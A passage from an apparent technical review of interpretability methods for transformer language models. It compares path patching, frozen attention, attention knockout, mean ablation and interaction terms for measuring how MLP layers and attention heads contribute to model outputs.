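These scores are precise, but they don't add up to the layer's total effect. In the toy model, the sender has four paths to the output. The direct path contributes 2, the path through the later MLP layer contributes 1, the path through the head contributes −1, and the path through both contributes 0. These sum to 2, but the total effect is 1 when everything can respond. The later MLP layer would add 1 if only the sender's change reached it, but in the full run the head's response first cancels half of that change.

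To avoid scoring every path, Brunello and colleagues search backwards from the logits and extend a path only while its effect stays above a threshold. On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, the search recovered 97.5% of the components in Wang and colleagues' circuit but only 47.6% of the connections. On a shared benchmark, they measured the distance between the circuit's behaviour and the model's, where lower is better. On GPT-2 small, the donor-swapping version scored 0.02, the same as edge patching, and the removal version scored 0.28. On Qwen-2.5, a deeper model, donor swapping scored 0.57, which was worse than edge patching at 0.49 and not much better than a random circuit at 0.72. The best method scored 0.01. Brunello and colleagues suspect that their search covered too few of the deeper model's paths.

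### Frozen attention in attribution graphs

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, freeze attention patterns for a different reason, which is to make contributions add up. They replace a model's MLP layers with a cross-layer transcoder, a set of sparsely active units called features, trained to reproduce the MLP outputs. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and every later one. For a given prompt, an attribution graph records how much each active feature contributes to each later feature and to the answer.

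These contributions are well defined only if features influence each other linearly. The transcoder takes care of the nonlinearity inside the MLP layers. Attention patterns and the denominators in the normalisation steps are nonlinear too, so Ameisen and colleagues fix both at their values from the actual run. The input $h_t$ to a feature $t$, before its activation threshold, then becomes a plain sum:

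$$h_t = \sum_s a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

Here $a_s$ is the activation of an earlier feature $s$, and $w_{s \to t}$ sums all the linear paths from $s$ to $t$, including those through the values of attention heads, whose patterns are frozen. If the patterns could change, one feature's contribution would depend on how the others affected them, and there would be no single correct way to divide the total among the features.

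The graph therefore shows what information moved between tokens, but not why the heads attended where they did. For example, Ameisen and colleagues' 18-layer model completes the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph contains clear routes from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", but "National" has minimal influence on the answer. The researchers suggest that "National" contributes mainly by influencing attention patterns, which the graph leaves out. An MLP layer that affects where a later head attends would likewise have weak edges, or none.

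Their validation experiments have the same limitation. They amplify or suppress a group of features and check whether later features change as the graph predicts, but they again keep the attention patterns from the undisturbed run. A correct prediction therefore supports the graph's description of how values flow but doesn't test its description of attention.

The same experiments require choosing which later MLP layers can respond to an intervention. Features write to many layers, so Ameisen and colleagues apply each intervention over a range of layers. MLP outputs within the range do not react to the intervention, while those beyond it are recomputed. If the range includes the layers whose features would have passed the signal on, the measured effect should shrink because it omits what those layers would have added, just as a direct effect can be smaller than one that includes later MLP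 layers.

### A large total effect without a direct one

*Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* shows how much isolated and contextual results can differ for the same layer. Poonia and Jain gave Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, a 16-layer model, multiple-choice questions from the MMLU exam and told it to answer as a particular kind of student. The prompts for a "good student" and a "bad student" differ by one token. For each of ten pairs of personas, they selected the questions that the model answered correctly under the first persona and incorrectly under the second. They then copied activations from the first run into the second and measured how much the logit of the correct option rose relative to the average logit of all four options.

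When attention was free to change, MLP layers 1 to 3 (counting from 1) and attention layers 9 to 11 had a consistently large effect. To measure the direct effect, Poonia and Jain left every later layer unchanged and swapped the MLP layer's contribution just before the final normalisation. In this test, only the MLP layers near the end of the network had any effect.

Part of this contrast follows from the architecture. Patching the first MLP layer only at the persona token worked nearly as well as patching it everywhere, and an MLP layer at that token has no direct path to the answer at the end of the prompt. The direct measurement is informative about the last token, where the early MLP layers could have contributed directly to the answer but evidently didn't. Their effect starts at the persona token, so it has to pass through attention in later layers. Poonia and Jain patched whole layers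 and whole heads, so their results do not distinguish a route through keys from one through values.

The pattern was similar in Llama 3.2 3B, while Qwen 2.5 1.5B also had a large effect at MLP layer 18. Because of how the questions were selected, the patching results describe how persona information travels only in cases where it changes the answer. Over all questions, the personas barely changed performance. The average probability of the correct answer was 0.0027 lower for personas with negative attributes than for those with positive ones.

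Testing layers one at a time can also hide their combined effect. On the IOI task, no single MLP layer after the first mattered much, but when Wang and colleagues knocked out all of these layers at once, the logit difference fell to −1.1, so the wrong name had the higher logit.

### Holding the MLP layers fixed instead

The experimenter can also reverse the test by changing something upstream, freezing the MLP layers, and measuring how much of the effect survives. The part of the effect that disappears depended on the MLP layers' response.

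Meng and colleagues did this for factual recall in GPT-2 XL, using a method they called causal tracing, which adds noise to the subject and then restores clean activations. They first restored activations in the ordinary model and let all later computation respond. Restoring a single MLP or attention layer had a negligible effect, so they restored ten neighbouring layers at a time. At the last token of the subject, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 percentage points, about 35% of the probability lost to the noise. Restoring attention outputs recovered up to 1.6 points, or about 9%. At the last token of the prompt, attention mattered more.

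Meng and colleagues also tested whether the MLP layers are needed to process a clean signal that arrives from elsewhere, which these two numbers do not show. They restored the whole residual stream at one layer and one subject token, and froze the MLP outputs at that token in their noised state. They describe this as severing the MLP layers from the graph. States in the lowest layers lost their effect on the answer, while states in higher layers kept most of theirs. The middle MLP layers seem to have already added what the answer required before the signal reached those higher layers. Severing attention in the same way did not produce this difference between lower and higher layers.

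This is good evidence that early states at the subject depend on later MLP layers there, but it doesn't show that attention is dispensable. Information about the subject can only reach the end of the prompt through attention heads that read it from other positions. In Meng and colleagues' account, MLP layers recall properties of the subject, and attention in higher layers copies them to the last token. The frozen MLP outputs may also do harm themselves, because they come from a noised subject and can contradict the restored state as well as fail to build on it. Attention in the first layers at the subject's last token was more prominent in GPT-J and GPT-NeoX than in GPT-2 XL, so the balance between attention and MLP layers varies from model to model.

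Meng and colleagues then used their results to choose where to edit facts. Their editing method, ROME, makes a small change to a weight matrix in one middle MLP layer so that the model gives a new answer. If causal tracing finds where a fact is stored, edits should work best at the layers with the largest tracing effects. Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested this prediction on 652 facts that GPT-J recalled correctly in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023). At layer 6, ROME's default, edits were slightly less successful where the tracing effect was larger, with a correlation of −0.13. At most other layers the correlation was close to zero.

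Hase and colleagues also measured how much of the variation in editing success each factor explained. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7%, the tracing effect alone 1.6%, and the two together 94.8%. These figures partly reflect a ceiling, since ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, leaving little variation for tracing to predict. But the finding held for other editing methods and measures of success. Even when they designed an editing task to resemble causal tracing, with the same noised subject and target answer, tracing explained only about 3% more of the variation.

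They think causal tracing addresses where a forward pass carries factual information, which is a separate question from where best to change that information, so they do not conclude that causal tracing is wrong. An edit at one layer may override what other layers contribute. A successful edit at a layer is therefore weak evidence that the fact is stored there, and a large patching effect is a poor guide to where an edit will work.

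Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, froze later MLP layers after a change to attention. They paired harmful requests with benign ones and scored how strongly the model's next-token logits favoured refusal over compliance. First they replaced attention outputs in a block of layers with those from the paired prompt, at the position just before the answer. Then they repeated the swap and reset the MLP outputs in some later layers to their values from the unmodified run. If the swap moves the score from $S_{clean}$ to $S_P$, and restoring the later outputs brings it to $S_{P+D}$, the fraction removed is

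$$\frac{S_P - S_{P+D}}{S_P - S_{clean}}$$

As a control, they restored attention outputs instead of MLP outputs in the same later layers. They chose the layers on one set of 50 prompt pairs and measured the effect on another 50.

| Model | Attention swapped in layers | Outputs restored in layers | Effect removed by restoring MLP outputs | Effect removed by restoring attention outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
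| Llama-3.1-8B | 10–17 | 22–23 | 26.5% | −15.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 16–19 | 20–23 | 79.4% | −34.6% |
| Gemma4-12B | 24–28 | 32–35 | 82.8% | 19.2% |

A negative figure means that restoration increased the effect of the swap. In a separate run on 100 pairs, which included more models but not the attention control, restoring MLP outputs in Qwen3.5-9B removed 19% of the effect in one direction and 11% in the other. Weng and colleagues also tried randomly drawn sets of later MLP layers in the three models from the table. These removed 30.0% to 84.4% of the effect, compared with 64.4% to 86.6% for the chosen layers. The gap was widest in Qwen3-8B, at 35 to 39 percentage points, and as small as 2 points in Gemma4-12B.

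## Removing or replacing what attention supplies

Path patching controls where an MLP layer's output can go. Researchers also intervene on the layer's input by removing or replacing what attention brings in from other tokens. The layer then recomputes its output, and the behaviour that remains shows how much the model can still do without that information.

An example with one attention head and made-up numbers shows how the methods differ. At the last token of an addition prompt, the head gives a weight of 0.5 to one operand, 0.3 to the first token and 0.2 to the last token itself. The values at those tokens are 4, 0 and 1, so the head adds 2.2 to the residual stream that the MLP layer reads.

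| Operation | Weights on operand, first token, last token | Head writes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 2.2 |
| Mask the operand | 0, 0.6, 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Mask the operand and the first token | 0, 0, 1 | 1 |
| Use the attention pattern from another prompt | 0.1, 0.7, 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Set the head's output to zero | irrelevant | 0 |
| Average the output over prompts with other operands | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 2.7 |

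In the last row, the operand's value averages 5 over the other prompts. An operation that removed only the operand would make the head write 0.2, but each of these operations also changes something else in the MLP layer's input.

### Masking chosen edges

The mildest intervention is attention knockout, which cuts chosen edges. An edge is the attention weight from one position to another within a head. *VLA-Trace* (2026), which studies models that turn images and instructions into robot actions, gives the formula

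$$\mathrm{Attn}(Q, K, V; M) = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}} + M\right)V$$

where $Q$, $K$ and $V$ hold the queries, keys and values, and $d$ is the size of a key. The mask $M$ is 0 for edges that stay and $-\infty$, or a very large negative number, for edges to be cut. A cut edge gets no weight, and the softmax redistributes its share among the others. In the example above, the last token's weight on itself doubles from 0.2 to 0.4. The MLP layer loses the operand and also receives more of everything else.

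A control can separate these two changes. *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models* (2026) cuts the edges through which tokens naming a cultural identity read an associated item. As a control, it cuts the same edges for an identity not associated with the item. Both cuts redistribute attention, so a drop that occurs only in the first case points to the loss of information the edges carried. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) also compares different kinds of edges in the same layers, such as those from an option's marker to its name and those from the marker to its description.

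Cutting an edge in one layer may have no effect because the model can read the same token in another layer. *Deneb-Vritra* therefore masks four consecutive layers at a time, in every head, and *VLA-Trace* also uses a window of layers. The window's position also matters. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) cut access to a trigger phrase that makes a model change language. Cutting it only in late layers had no effect, because attention had already written the trigger's information into the residual stream, where the MLP layers could still use it.

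That experiment set the trigger's keys and values to zero instead of adding a mask. A key of zero gives a score of 0, not $-\infty$, so a head can still put weight on the trigger's position, but the zero value adds nothing to the head's output. This weakens the output, whereas a mask increases the head's weight on other positions.

*A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* (2026) masks whole regions of a prompt over five layers and warns that the effect depends on the region and the layers chosen. Its score divides the change in the answer's log probability by the original log probability, so the same drop looks larger in a more confident model. For example, a drop of 0.5 counts as 50% if the original value was −1, but as 250% if it was −0.2.

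Masks can also leave indirect routes open. If the last token can't attend to the first operand but the second operand's token can, the last token may still get information about the first operand through the second operand's token. To show that an MLP layer works without information about an operand, the experimenter has to block these routes as well.

### Replacing the pattern but keeping the values

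Instead of cutting attention, an experimenter can redirect it by replacing the heads' attention patterns with those from another run while keeping the recipient run's values. An intervention of this kind produced the 26% fall in MLP contributions in *Look Before You Leap*.

Variengien and Winsor gave Pythia-2.8B short stories, each followed by a question. The recipient prompts asked for the season, and the donor prompts used the same stories but asked for the main character's name. They replaced every head's attention weights on the story with those from the donor run, then rescaled the weights to sum to 1. Because the story comes before the question, the model's activations at the story's tokens can't depend on the question. The heads therefore read the same values from the story as in the donor run, with nearly the same weights, but the last token's residual stream still came from a prompt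 about the season.

For comparison, they did not intervene on attention, and instead replaced the whole residual stream at the last token, at layer 16, with its value from another prompt, which told a different story and asked for a character's name. The model then answered that prompt's question about the story in its own prompt.

| Intervention | Heads' direct effects, compared with the reference run | MLP layers' direct effects, compared with the reference run | Probability of the character's name |
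|---|---|---|---|
| Replace attention patterns | +9.2% | −26.0% | 0.14 |
| Replace the residual stream at layer 16 | −11.4% | +4.8% | 0.69 |

In both rows, the reference run uses the same story but asks about the name. Replacing the patterns was not enough to make the model answer the new question confidently. Replacing the stream supplied the question, and the later MLP layers then contributed about as much as usual. In 98 of 106 combinations of model and task, replacing the stream raised the corresponding answer to at least 70% of the probability the model normally assigns to a correct answer.

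Variengien and Winsor suspect, but did not test, that late MLP layers suppress the name that the heads fetch because it doesn't match the question about the season. A simpler possibility is that some MLP layers normally strengthen a name when the residual stream contains a question about a name, and that signal was missing here. The average of −26% fits both explanations. Measuring each layer separately would help distinguish them, because layers that suppress the name should have negative direct effects, while layers that lack a signal should have effects closer to zero.

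The average may also hide large differences between prompts. On average, only 18% of the components with large direct effects were the same from one prompt to another. The overlap was 73% to 83% when the prompt stayed the same and only the corrupted prompts used for the measurement changed.

*Look Before You Leap* notes that Pythia, like GPT-J, runs attention and the MLP layer in parallel. Changing the attention pattern in the last layer therefore doesn't affect any MLP layer.

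### Replacing attention outputs

Replacing a head's output overrides both its attention pattern and its values. If every head's output in a block is set to zero, the MLP layer receives only the residual stream that entered the block. This removes the information the heads moved from other tokens, anything they computed from the current token, and the constant part of their output, whose removal makes zero ablation disruptive.

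*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023) set the outputs of attention or MLP layers to zero and measured how strongly the representation of a subject, such as a person's name, reflected that subject's known attributes. In GPT-2, zeroing early MLP layers reduced this score by about 88%, while zeroing attention layers reduced it by less than 30%. The MLP layers can evidently add many of the attributes without the removed attention outputs. The score measures attributes at the subject's position, not the model's answer at the end of the prompt.

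The measured contribution of attention can also depend on the test. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) first severed attention layers and found small drops of 8.25% in Qwen-2.5-1.5B and −0.14% in a DeepSeek model built on Qwen, compared with 83.55% and 83.60% for MLP layers. A second experiment knocked out attention or MLP layers and measured how often the model still produced the right kind of object. Blocking early attention layers also caused a substantial drop in both models. The paper considers the second test more reliable for attention, so the small attention drops in the first are weak evidence that MLP layers recall facts alone.

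Replacing attention outputs with those from a donor run, as Weng and colleagues did, avoids the problems of zeroing them because the donor outputs have a realistic size and include the usual constant parts. But the MLP layer then receives them together with a residual stream from a different prompt, a combination that ordinary text may never produce.

### Averaging the context away

Averaging can remove information about one particular prompt while keeping what attention supplies on every prompt of the same kind. Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *All for One*, used this to find out how little communication between tokens a model needs for mental arithmetic, such as completing "42 + 20 - 15 = " without writing out any steps. They replaced each token's residual stream after the first $L_{wait}$ layers with

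$$\tilde{x}_t^{(L_{wait})} = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim P(x \mid x_t)}\big[m(x', t, L_{wait})\big]$$

where $m(x', t, L_{wait})$ is the stream at position $t$ after those layers on prompt $x'$. This is context-aware mean ablation, or CAMA. For the 20 in the example, the average covers prompts with the same operators and a 20 in the same place, but other numbers. Ordinary mean ablation would average over different numbers in that place too, and so delete the 20 itself.

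The averaged vector still reflects the token, its position and the kind of problem, but contains no information about the 42. Later tokens can't influence earlier ones, so the experimenter only has to vary the numbers before the 20. Mamidanna and colleagues call this stage "waiting", although attention is fully active in every averaged run. CAMA removes only the part of attention's contribution that depends on the other numbers in the prompt.

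CAMA has to start at the first layer. For later layers, attention-based peeking applies the mask from the knockout formula to every edge outside a chosen set. The set $K_t$ of positions that token $t$ may read contains all positions up to $t$ in full peeking and only $t$ in self-peeking.

In both cases they also kept attention to the first token, a special marker for the beginning of the text, because removing it severely hurt performance. Heads often put weight on this token, and masking it moves that weight to the remaining tokens. In the example at the start of this section, masking both the operand and the first token leaves all the weight on the last token. Its contribution rises from 0.2 to 1, so the MLP layer receives a much larger input from it than usual.

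#### The three-stage circuit for A+B+C

Mamidanna and colleagues searched for the smallest working circuit in Llama-3-8B, a model with 32 layers. The operands were whole numbers from 0 to 100. They measured a circuit's faithfulness as its accuracy on the prompts that the full model answers correctly:

$$\text{faithfulness}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\big[s(x) = y \mid m(x) = y\big]$$

Here $s(x)$ and $m(x)$ are the answers of the circuit and the full model, and $y$ is the correct answer. The search had three steps:

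1. They applied CAMA to more and more layers. Faithfulness stayed high for up to 15 layers (0 to 14) and collapsed at 16.
2. In the remaining layers, they let only the last token read other positions. Every other token could read only itself and the first token. Performance did not fall.
3. They then shortened the period in which the last token could read the others. Two layers, 15 and 16, were enough.

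The last token therefore receives nothing new about the operands in the final 15 layers, and the circuit still has a faithfulness of 0.995. No other token needs to compute A+B first. Most of the problem-specific computation must happen at the last token, after two layers that transfer operand information to it.

This final stage contains MLP layers and heads that can attend only to the first and last tokens. Those heads can still transform what is already in the last token's stream, so the result doesn't show that the MLP layers compute the sum alone. When Mamidanna and colleagues projected component outputs onto the vocabulary, the correct answer became prominent around layer 24. Heads in layers 26 and 28 consistently predicted it, but it had already appeared in earlier MLP outputs.

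They also masked the last token's attention to the other tokens in the full model, one layer at a time. Masking at layer 15 caused a large drop on every task, and masking at layer 16 affected all but two. Layer 13 also mattered for A−B+C and A−B−C, although the circuit answers A−B−C almost perfectly without any prompt-specific communication at that layer. The circuit is therefore sufficient but not complete for A−B−C.

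Few heads were needed for the transfer. Removing 59 of the 64 heads in layers 15 and 16 still left accuracy on A+B+C at 95.5% in the circuit and 98.8% in the full model. Three of the important heads each attended to a different operand.

#### Where the circuit works less well

The same choice of layers gave mixed results on other operations:

| Operation | Faithfulness, Llama-3-8B | Faithfulness, Llama-3.1-8B |
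|---|---|---|
| A+B+C | 0.995 | 0.995 |
| A+B−C | 0.944 | 0.974 |
| A−B+C | 0.312 | 0.967 |
| A−B−C | 0.995 | 0.983 |
| A+B | 0.854 | 0.771 |
| A−B | 0.987 | 0.889 |
| A×B | 0.710 | 0.503 |
| A÷B | 0.887 | 0.779 |

The full Llama-3-8B answers only 29.6% of A−B+C prompts correctly, so the low faithfulness on those prompts may reflect inconsistent methods in the model itself. The prompt format seems to partly explain why faithfulness is lower for A+B than for A+B+C. Faithfulness on A+B rose from 0.854 to 1.000 when the prompt read "The sum of A and B is".

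The circuit failed on word problems and Python code. For addition, its faithfulness was 0.005 on a story about cookies and 0.001 on a short program, although the full model answered both almost perfectly. Mamidanna and colleagues conclude that these tasks need additional components for understanding language or code. If the averaged prompts differed only in their numbers, as they did in the other tasks, the averages should still reflect the story. That would suggest that the model also needs to pass information about the specific numbers between tokens in layers other than the two transfer layers, perhaps to connect each number with its owner.

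Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J needed a shorter waiting period (9 layers) and a longer transfer (7 or 8 layers). With these settings, their faithfulness on two-operand problems ranged from 0.440 to 0.794. All four models represent each number in these problems as one token. Qwen and Gemma split numbers into digits, so the method would need to be extended for them.

#### Why simpler ablations failed

Mamidanna and colleagues also replaced CAMA with four simpler methods in the Llama circuit. None had a faithfulness above zero.

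| Method | State that each token receives after the waiting layers |
|---|---|
| Direct embedding copy | its original embedding |
| Random token mean ablation | an average over prompts in which the other tokens are random |
| Self-peek as waiting | the result of reading only itself and the first token in every layer |
| Isolated forward pass | the result of running it in a two-token prompt, after the first token |

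The last two are the most informative about MLP layers. In both, the early MLP layers run normally on the right token, but attention supplies almost nothing else. The later layers can't use the resulting states, even though CAMA shows that those layers don't need early information about the other numbers. The states seem to lack the information that this is an arithmetic problem with a particular structure.

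Starting the transfer stage at layer 6 or earlier made performance worse than waiting longer, because tokens before the last can then attend only to themselves and the first token. An early MLP layer at an operand may therefore need its usual context even if it does no arithmetic with the other operands. However, Mamidanna and colleagues used CAMA to choose the 15 waiting layers, so the alternatives' scores of zero show only that they fail over this long period. They might do better over a shorter one.

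#### Average attention in ordinary text

In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) measured how much attention a token such as "October" gives to every other token in each head, on average across a corpus of ordinary text. They used these fixed weights to predict each token's average representation layer by layer, running the model's own MLP layers on the result.

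The predictions were accurate in several models. In GPT-2, their cosine similarity with the true averages, after centring, was above 0.9 through the middle layers and above 0.75 in the last. Running each token alone after the first token gave worse predictions at every layer, and the gap grew with depth. Even the average output of an MLP layer therefore depends on a typical context, which agrees with the failure of the isolated forward pass in arithmetic.

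Predicting an average representation is easier than predicting the next word. When Adler and colleagues replaced every attention head's output with its average in three Pythia models, the replacement did not affect the loss early in training. It raised the loss from about the time the models learned to copy repeated patterns, because the ways the heads' outputs differed from their averages had become useful.

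The two averaging methods also differ in when they run the MLP layers, which can change the result. CAMA runs them on real prompts and averages the resulting streams, while Adler and colleagues average the input first and run the MLP layer once. If a neuron outputs $\max(0, x - 1.5)$ and its input is 1 on half of the prompts and 2 on the other half, its average output is 0.25, but its output for the average input of 1.5 is 0. An average may also be a state that no real prompt produces, so a failure after averaging doesn't always mean that the missing information was necessary.

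### Separating the MLP layer's response to attention

These interventions change an MLP layer's input and observe the result. One can also try to divide its output into a part due to attention and a part due to the rest of the stream. Let $a$ be the attention output and $h$ the stream entering the block. Leaving normalisation aside,

$$\mathrm{mlp}(a + h) = \mathrm{mlp}(a) + \mathrm{mlp}(h) + c$$

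The compensation term $c$ is the remainder after the first two terms. *Skill Path* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses this split to remove one path through an MLP layer without disturbing the others. Normally, removing a head's contribution changes the input to the whole nonlinear function, which also changes how the layer responds to its other inputs.

The neuron from the previous example shows what $c$ contains. It outputs the amount by which its input exceeds 1.5.

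| $a$ | $h$ | Output for $a + h$ | Output for $a$ alone | Output for $h$ alone | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | −1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |

In the first row, the neuron acts as an AND gate. Neither input produces any output alone, so the compensation term equals the whole output of 0.5. Removing either input therefore lowers the output by 0.5, and the two removal effects add up to 1, twice the actual output. The compensation term is a simple case of interaction, with zero as the baseline for both inputs.

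If an MLP layer were linear and had no bias, $c$ would always be zero. *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (2026) trained a gate to predict whether the nonlinearity matters for each token in GPT-2 Medium. In layer 23, the gate scored 0.609 with the full input, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.605 with only the contextual part and 0.567 with only the token's embedding, so context was the better predictor, though all three scores are low.

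Several heads write into $a$ at once, so their joint effects need a further term. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Language Skills via Path-Level Circuit Discovery*, an earlier version of the work, derive both terms. With $a_k$ for the output of head $k$, they are

$$c_1 = \mathrm{mlp}\Big(h + \sum_k a_k\Big) - \mathrm{mlp}(h) - \mathrm{mlp}\Big(\sum_k a_k\Big)$$
$$c_2 = \mathrm{mlp}\Big(\sum_k a_k\Big) - \sum_k \mathrm{mlp}(a_k)$$

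The first contains the joint effect of the stream and attention, and the second contains the joint effect of the heads. Together with the separate responses and the bias terms, they reproduce the layer exactly. In GPT-2 small, this gives 29 parts per layer, including one for each head's route through the MLP layer.

An exact sum doesn't guarantee that each part describes something the model does. The published decomposition normalises each part separately before passing it to the MLP layer. Even a tiny head output therefore reaches the MLP layer at full size, and the compensation terms have to make up the difference. As a result, the term for a single head describes the MLP layer's response to an input it never receives in the normal run.

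Chen and colleagues always keep the compensation terms when they prune the model to find a circuit, because these terms vanish only if the MLP layer has at most one input. For the AND gate above, pruning could then discard both separate paths without changing the output, and the circuit would not show that the neuron depends on both inputs. In arithmetic, different heads bring different operands to the last token, so if a neuron responds only to a combination of operands, its whole output may be in $c_2$.

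## Why isolated and contextual effects differ

The isolated and contextual effects of an MLP layer can differ for two reasons. Patching the layer may change the outputs of later attention heads. Even if it doesn't, the same MLP output may have a different effect when the heads around it carry different information.

Let $Y(m, A)$ be the score when the MLP layer outputs $m$ in attention context $A$. This is the function $F$ from the first section, with 0 now standing for the recipient value and 1 for the donor value. For example, $Y(1,0)$ is the score with the donor MLP output and attention held at its recipient value. Token embeddings and earlier MLP outputs keep their recipient values, while later MLP layers recompute from their inputs.

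### Response: later heads react to the patch

Under free attention, the heads after the patched layer recompute and produce a new context $A^{*}$. Adding and subtracting $Y(1,0)$ splits the contextual effect into two parts:

$$Y(1,A^{*}) - Y(0,0) = \underbrace{Y(1,0) - Y(0,0)}_{\text{isolated effect}} + \underbrace{Y(1,A^{*}) - Y(1,0)}_{\text{response}}$$

In the toy model from the discussion of path patching, the isolated effect was 3 and the effect was 1 once the later head's output could change, so the response is −2.

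The response differs from the indirect effect, which *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* computes by subtracting the direct effect from the total effect. In the toy model, the indirect effect is 1 − 2 = −1. The response differs because the isolated effect includes the later MLP layer's contribution of 1 under held attention, which the direct effect excludes. The response and the indirect effect are equal if the experimenter also freezes later MLP layers when measuring the isolated effect.

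A large response may occur because the later heads carry the MLP layer's information to the answer, or because they strengthen or partly cancel an effect that the layer has without them. Path patching can distinguish these cases.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, found signs that some attention heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku respond when others are disrupted. The model completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". When they suppressed the features that help certain heads find the earlier "Sally", the model gave generic aunts' names instead. This required intervening on roughly 3% to 10% of the heads, but fewer than half as many when they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads. They suspect that later heads normally start attending to the name when earlier ones stop,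 which would be a form of self-repair. The experiment changed what the heads read rather than an MLP output, but freezing attention patterns would also remove this kind of response to an MLP patch.

### Interaction: the same output in a different context

Donor attention replaces the context with a fixed alternative, so a later head's response can't explain why the MLP patch has a different effect there. The difference between its effects under donor and held attention is the interaction:

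$$\mathrm{INT} = \big[Y(1,1) - Y(0,1)\big] - \big[Y(1,0) - Y(0,0)\big] = Y(1,1) - Y(1,0) - Y(0,1) + Y(0,0)$$

Two invented examples show what its sign means. In the first, the answer needs both the MLP output and the attention context:

| Joint need | Recipient MLP output | Donor MLP output | Effect of the MLP patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient attention | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Donor attention | 0.5 | 3.0 | 2.5 |

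The isolated effect is 0.2, which suggests that the layer hardly matters. With donor attention, the same patch is worth 2.5, so the interaction is 2.3. In the other example, either source is nearly enough by itself:

| Redundancy | Recipient MLP output | Donor MLP output | Effect of the MLP patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient attention | 0 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Donor attention | 2.8 | 3.0 | 0.2 |

Here the isolated effect is large and the donor-attention effect is small, for an interaction of −2.6.

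Both donor values together add 3.0 in each example, and that total can be divided between the MLP layer and attention in more than one way. Averaging the two effects of the MLP patch gives almost the same value in both examples, 1.35 under joint need and 1.5 under redundancy, although the layer plays opposite roles in them.

Reversing the roles of the two prompts swaps the isolated and donor-attention effects and flips their signs. If the recipient in the joint-need example is instead the run that scores 3.0, patching the MLP layer under held attention lowers the score by 2.5. With the other run's attention in place, it lowers the score by only 0.2. The interaction is still 2.3. The swap is exact only if nothing besides the MLP output and attention differs between the runs. A paper that reports an isolated effect therefore needs to state which prompt was the recipient.

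INT excludes attention's contribution to the MLP layer's own computation, because $m$ is a stored vector. If a head matters only because it supplies the layer's input, swapping that head changes nothing once the MLP output is fixed. The MLP patch then has the same effect in both contexts, and INT is zero. INT therefore describes only the joint effects that arise after the layer, not those inside it, which the compensation term in the previous section describes.

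### AND, OR and additive gates

The AND and OR cases of Heimersheim and Nanda are extreme versions of these examples. If a correct answer scores 3, the values of $Y(0,0)$, $Y(1,0)$, $Y(0,1)$ and $Y(1,1)$ are 0, 0, 0 and 3 for an AND, and 0, 3, 3 and 3 for an OR. With a clean donor prompt, the isolated effect corresponds to denoising the MLP layer alone. The donor-attention effect corresponds to noising the layer, because this effect compares the clean pair with a pair in which only the MLP output is corrupted. The measured effect of the MLP layer is therefore zero when denoising an AND or noising an OR.

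Many components simply add their contributions. If the four scores are 0, 1, 2 and 3, the MLP patch adds 1 in either context, and INT is zero. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, call this an ADDER gate. They argue that noising can find all the connections in AND and ADDER gates, and that denoising can find all those in OR and ADDER gates. Their method searches for circuits with both noising and denoising, and labels a connection AND if only noising finds it, OR if only denoising finds it, and ADDER if both do.

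They checked the labels on the IOI task in GPT-2 small by removing one or two connections into the same component. Removing two connections did about as much damage as removing one for AND gates, and substantially more for ADDER gates. For OR gates, removing one connection did little damage. OR gates almost always joined components with the same function, while AND gates typically joined components with different functions.

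However, the labels depend on the search method. If noising returns a much larger circuit than denoising, some ADDER connections look like AND connections, so Chen and colleagues matched the two circuits in size. Testing connections one by one gave nearly equal numbers of the three types, but learning which connections to keep gave far more ADDER connections. These counts are therefore poor evidence of how common each type of gate is in GPT-2.

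### Why noising and denoising give different estimates

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, prove that the gap between noising and denoising is itself an interaction. Let $a$ be the clean prompt, $a'$ the corrupted prompt, and $M(a)$ a component's activation on $a$. $Y(a)$ is the ordinary score on $a$, and $Y(a, M(a'))$ is the score when the model runs on $a$ with the component's activation from $a'$. Denoising and noising then estimate

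$$\mathrm{PIE} = Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a')$$
$$\mathrm{NIE} = Y(a) - Y(a, M(a'))$$

which causal mediation analysis calls the pure and natural indirect effects. Subtracting one from the other gives

$$\mathrm{NIE} - \mathrm{PIE} = Y(a) - Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a, M(a')) + Y(a') = \mathrm{INT}$$

This has the same form as the interaction in the tables, but it involves more than attention because the component interacts with everything that bypasses it. For an MLP layer, that is the whole residual stream entering it, including token embeddings and the outputs of earlier MLP layers. All later layers also recompute in each run. PIE and NIE are therefore both contextual effects under free attention, measured in opposite directions, and their difference doesn't isolate attention's share of the interaction. Measuring that share requires the four scores $Y(m, A)$.

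Both activations have to come from actual prompts. Vaidyanathan and colleagues note that PIE and INT are undefined under mean ablation, because no single input produces the average activation.

### When the interaction is large, small or zero

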